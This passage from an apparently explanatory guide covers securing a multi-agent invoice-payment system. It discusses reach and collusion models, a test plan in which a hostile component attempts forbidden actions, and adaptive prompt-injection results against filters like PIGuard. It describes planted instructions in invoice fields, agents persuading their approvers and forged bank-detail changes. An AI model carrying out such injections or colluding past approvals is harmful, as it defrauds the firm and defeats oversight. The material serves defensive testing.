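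Other restrictions make the question easy. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Their work led to the take-grant model, in which a user with the "take" right over another can take any of that user's rights, and a user with the "grant" right over another can give that user any of its own. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a fast test of this kind.

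A deployer can therefore choose to build a system it can analyse. The invoice firm does this by fixing the list of components and letting none of them grant permissions. If a system has to create agents while it runs, attenuation helps by giving each new agent only part of its creator's permissions. The group can then never gain an action that no agent had at the start.

Administrators need separate treatment, because an administrator who can grant any permission would make every action reachable. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing such trusted users from the table before checking whether a right can leak. The firm can do the same with its platform administrator and protect that account by other means.

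### "A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI"

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a formal version of reach for a whole company. It argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because it limits what each agent may access but not what several agents can do by combining their permissions.

His theory starts with a distance between actions. It arranges the company's resources in a tree, like an organisation chart. For actions *a* and *b* on two different resources:

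*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* · 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, the distance between two highly sensitive resources in different parts of the finance division is 1.75/32, or about 0.055. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, it is 1.75/8, or about 0.219.

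An arrow runs from agent *U* to agent *V* if two conditions hold. First, *U* can write something that *V* reads, or the two can communicate directly. Second, the largest distance between their relevant actions is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is the set of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

Parisel also defines three patterns of "collusion", a term that doesn't imply intent:

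- an agent that approves another's access can also influence that agent;
- an agent can influence the one that approves its access;
- agents linked by influence can together act in two areas that company policy keeps apart.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it contains none of these patterns, the company has authorised every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy covers too great a distance. At the invoice firm, checking for the second pattern would flag a Payment agent that could attach a persuasive note to the draft the Checker reviews.

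Parisel proves only that the distance obeys a strong form of the triangle inequality and that lowering θ or adding agents to a group never removes a finding of collusion. A finding of no collusion at one threshold therefore also holds at every higher threshold, but may not hold at lower ones. He does not prove that a system satisfying his conditions is safe, and he has not tested the theory on a real system. He presents the theory as a way to find arrangements that need review.

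The threshold is the assumption most likely to mislead a deployer. In Parisel's example, one agent writes a release decision that another reads. The distance is only about 0.014, so with θ at 0.219 the graph omits the arrow, even though the link is real. He leaves such local links to ordinary permission controls. But suppose the Records agent could still edit suppliers' bank details, and the firm kept all its payment resources in the finance division. A forged letter could then redirect a payment without anything leaving finance, and the graph would omit the agent-to-agent link that made this possible. With θ at zero, the graph would include it. The firm's five components form only ten pairs, so it doesn't need a threshold.

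Other assumptions overstate the danger. Parisel counts any direct communication as influence in both directions, whatever the messages can contain, so the Reader would still count as reaching four actions after the firm switched to typed fields. The theory also leaves out timing and puts zero distance between reading a record and deleting it.

### Attacking one component at a time

A calculation of reach describes the system as the firm believes it to be. Only a test can show whether the settings match, and the firm can run one like this:

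1. Build a copy of the system with test accounts and no connection to the internet or the real bank. The intrusions during Irregular's tests show why the isolation matters.
2. Replace one component with a program that the tester controls, and give it that component's credentials. The test then assumes that an attack on the model has already succeeded.
3. Attempt every forbidden action at least once. The role table permits 6 of the 40 component-action pairs, which leaves 34 to try across the five components.
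4. Misuse the actions and messages that the component is allowed.
5. Process ordinary invoices, both with and without an attack in progress.
6. Withdraw the component's access while it is still sending requests.
7. Restore the component and move on to the next.

The fourth step takes the most thought, because a simple check of permissions would allow many of these attempts. The firm might start with these:

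| Hostile component | Attempt | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Puts a sentence addressed to the Planner in the invoice-number field | The field's required format |
| Planner | Requests a token for a supplier with no matched invoice | The token service |
| Records agent | Asks another agent on vendor C's platform to edit bank details | The platform's discovery settings and the other agent's permissions |
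| Payment agent | Uses one token to submit a second draft | The gateway's record of used tokens |
| Checker | Approves a draft that does not match its purchase order | The matching program and the Approver |

The firm should measure the share of attacks the system refused, the share of legitimate actions it wrongly refused, the share of tasks it completed and how long it took to withdraw access. The share of attacks refused means little alone, since a system that refuses everything scores 100%. The firm should also count completed tasks separately for the runs under attack, because if one planted instruction stops the whole day's invoices, an attacker can delay payments without stealing any money.

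To measure withdrawal time, the tester can have the hostile component send a request to each service every second and note the last request each service accepts. The slowest service determines the withdrawal time. If the gateway stopped accepting a token after two seconds but another service accepted it for seven minutes, the withdrawal time would be seven minutes.

The firm should repeat both the message tests and the 34 direct tests after any vendor's update, and after any change to its own prompts, tools or settings. For example, if vendor C's update switched on agent discovery, the system would still refuse every direct attempt, and only the attempt to recruit another agent would reveal the change.

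### How much a clean result proves

Many of these checks run in ordinary software, which gives the same answer to the same request every time. Repeating an identical request therefore adds almost nothing, and the tester should vary the requests. Tests that depend on a model's behaviour do need repeating, because an attack may fail nine times and succeed the tenth.

Suppose the firm plants instructions in 100 test invoices and none of them succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

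*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a firm tests its system with 100 malicious invoices and none succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If the true rate were that high and the firm received 60 such invoices over a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 83%. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the firm would need 2,995 trials without a successful attack. A single success in 100 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

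The trials are often less independent than they look. If the tester ran ten attacks ten times each, and the model always responded to a given attack in the same way, the firm would have only ten independent results, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker will look for other kinds. This is a reason to give more weight to the tests with a hostile component, whose results do not depend on how the attacker took it over.

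### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attack uses fixed wording, so a defence can score well by recognising that wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this attack with ones that adapt to the defence. The simulated attacker can write text the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but sees only whether the attack worked.

AutoDojo first scores a set of existing attacks. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then reads the five highest-scoring attacks so far, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. AutoDojo tries the new attack on several user requests that lead the agent to the same text, then adds the attack and its score to the set. Six rounds are enough to change the results considerably.

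PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. For another filter, DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Designs that restrict an agent's actions or track where its data came from generally held up better. (One of these, ROPE, comes from some of the same researchers.)

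A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence looked nearly perfect.

The main results on adaptive testing come from small models, and the rates may be very different for the models a firm would buy today. Against some weak defences, the adapted attacks did worse than the fixed one, because Ma and colleagues required them to differ from the attacks they started with. A tester should therefore use both fixed and adapted attacks. The simulated attacker was also fairly limited. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who fully knew the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

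Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, they succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside text, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of request that named the action. With PIGuard on, adapted attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time for the open-ended requests and 17.3% for those that specified everything. The invoice firm's tests should therefore use requests as vague as the ones its staff make. "Pay this invoice" leaves the amount and supplier to the document, and "deal with this supplier's email" leaves the action open too.

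### Tracing an action across vendors

A test can miss a fault that later causes a bad payment, and the firm will then need its logs to find out what happened. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that when agents delegate to other agents, the chain of authority must lead back to a human in a form that people can interpret. For the €4,200 payment, the records would have to connect like this:

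| Record | Who keeps it | What connects it to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer | The bank | The payment reference |
| The approval, with a fingerprint of the values | The firm's release program | The draft's number |
| The draft | The accounting platform | The draft's number |
| The decision to allow the draft, and the rule applied | The firm's gateway | Token T-0093 |
| The token, naming the Payment agent and the Planner | The firm's token service | Grant G-1007 |
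| The day's grant | The firm's token service | Ends with clerk-07 |

The gateway uses its own credential at the accounting platform, so the platform never receives the token. Without the gateway's record, an action there could be traced only to the gateway's account.

This chain shows who authorised the payment but not what influenced it. To trace the influences, the firm also needs to store the original email, the Reader's output, the purchase order and the result of each check under the invoice number. In AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, finding the user who planted the instruction would have required a record of what the agents read, because a record of authority would have led only to the administrator who started the agents.

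The firm cannot see inside its vendors' components, so it should log everything it sends to them and everything they return, with the time and, if the vendor discloses it, the model version. It should also log refused requests, which may be the first sign of an attack. Because these records contain suppliers' details, the firm has to restrict who can read them.

To test the logs, the firm can pick 20 random past payments and a few refused requests, then ask someone who did not build the system to trace each one to a person and a source document. If the tester cannot trace one, a record is missing.

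### Unused permissions and drift

The firm can also use logs to find permissions that a component does not need. With the shared key, 34 of the 40 component-action pairs should never appear in the log. The firm can switch off an unused permission and watch for refusals, since a year-end task may still need it. If a legitimate task fails, somebody will notice and can ask for the permission back.

Permissions also drift from what the firm approved. The firm can detect this by comparing the approved role table with the permissions each service currently lists.

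For example, an administrator might let the Payment agent edit bank details for a week to clear a backlog and forget to remove the permission. The role table would grow only from six entries to seven. With typed fields, the total reach of the five components would rise from 10 to 12, because the Planner could also have the Payment agent make these edits. With free text, it would rise from 20 to 25, and an instruction planted in an invoice could change a supplier's account number. The draft payment would then take that number from the supplier's record, and the Approver's screen would show the forger's account as the one on file.
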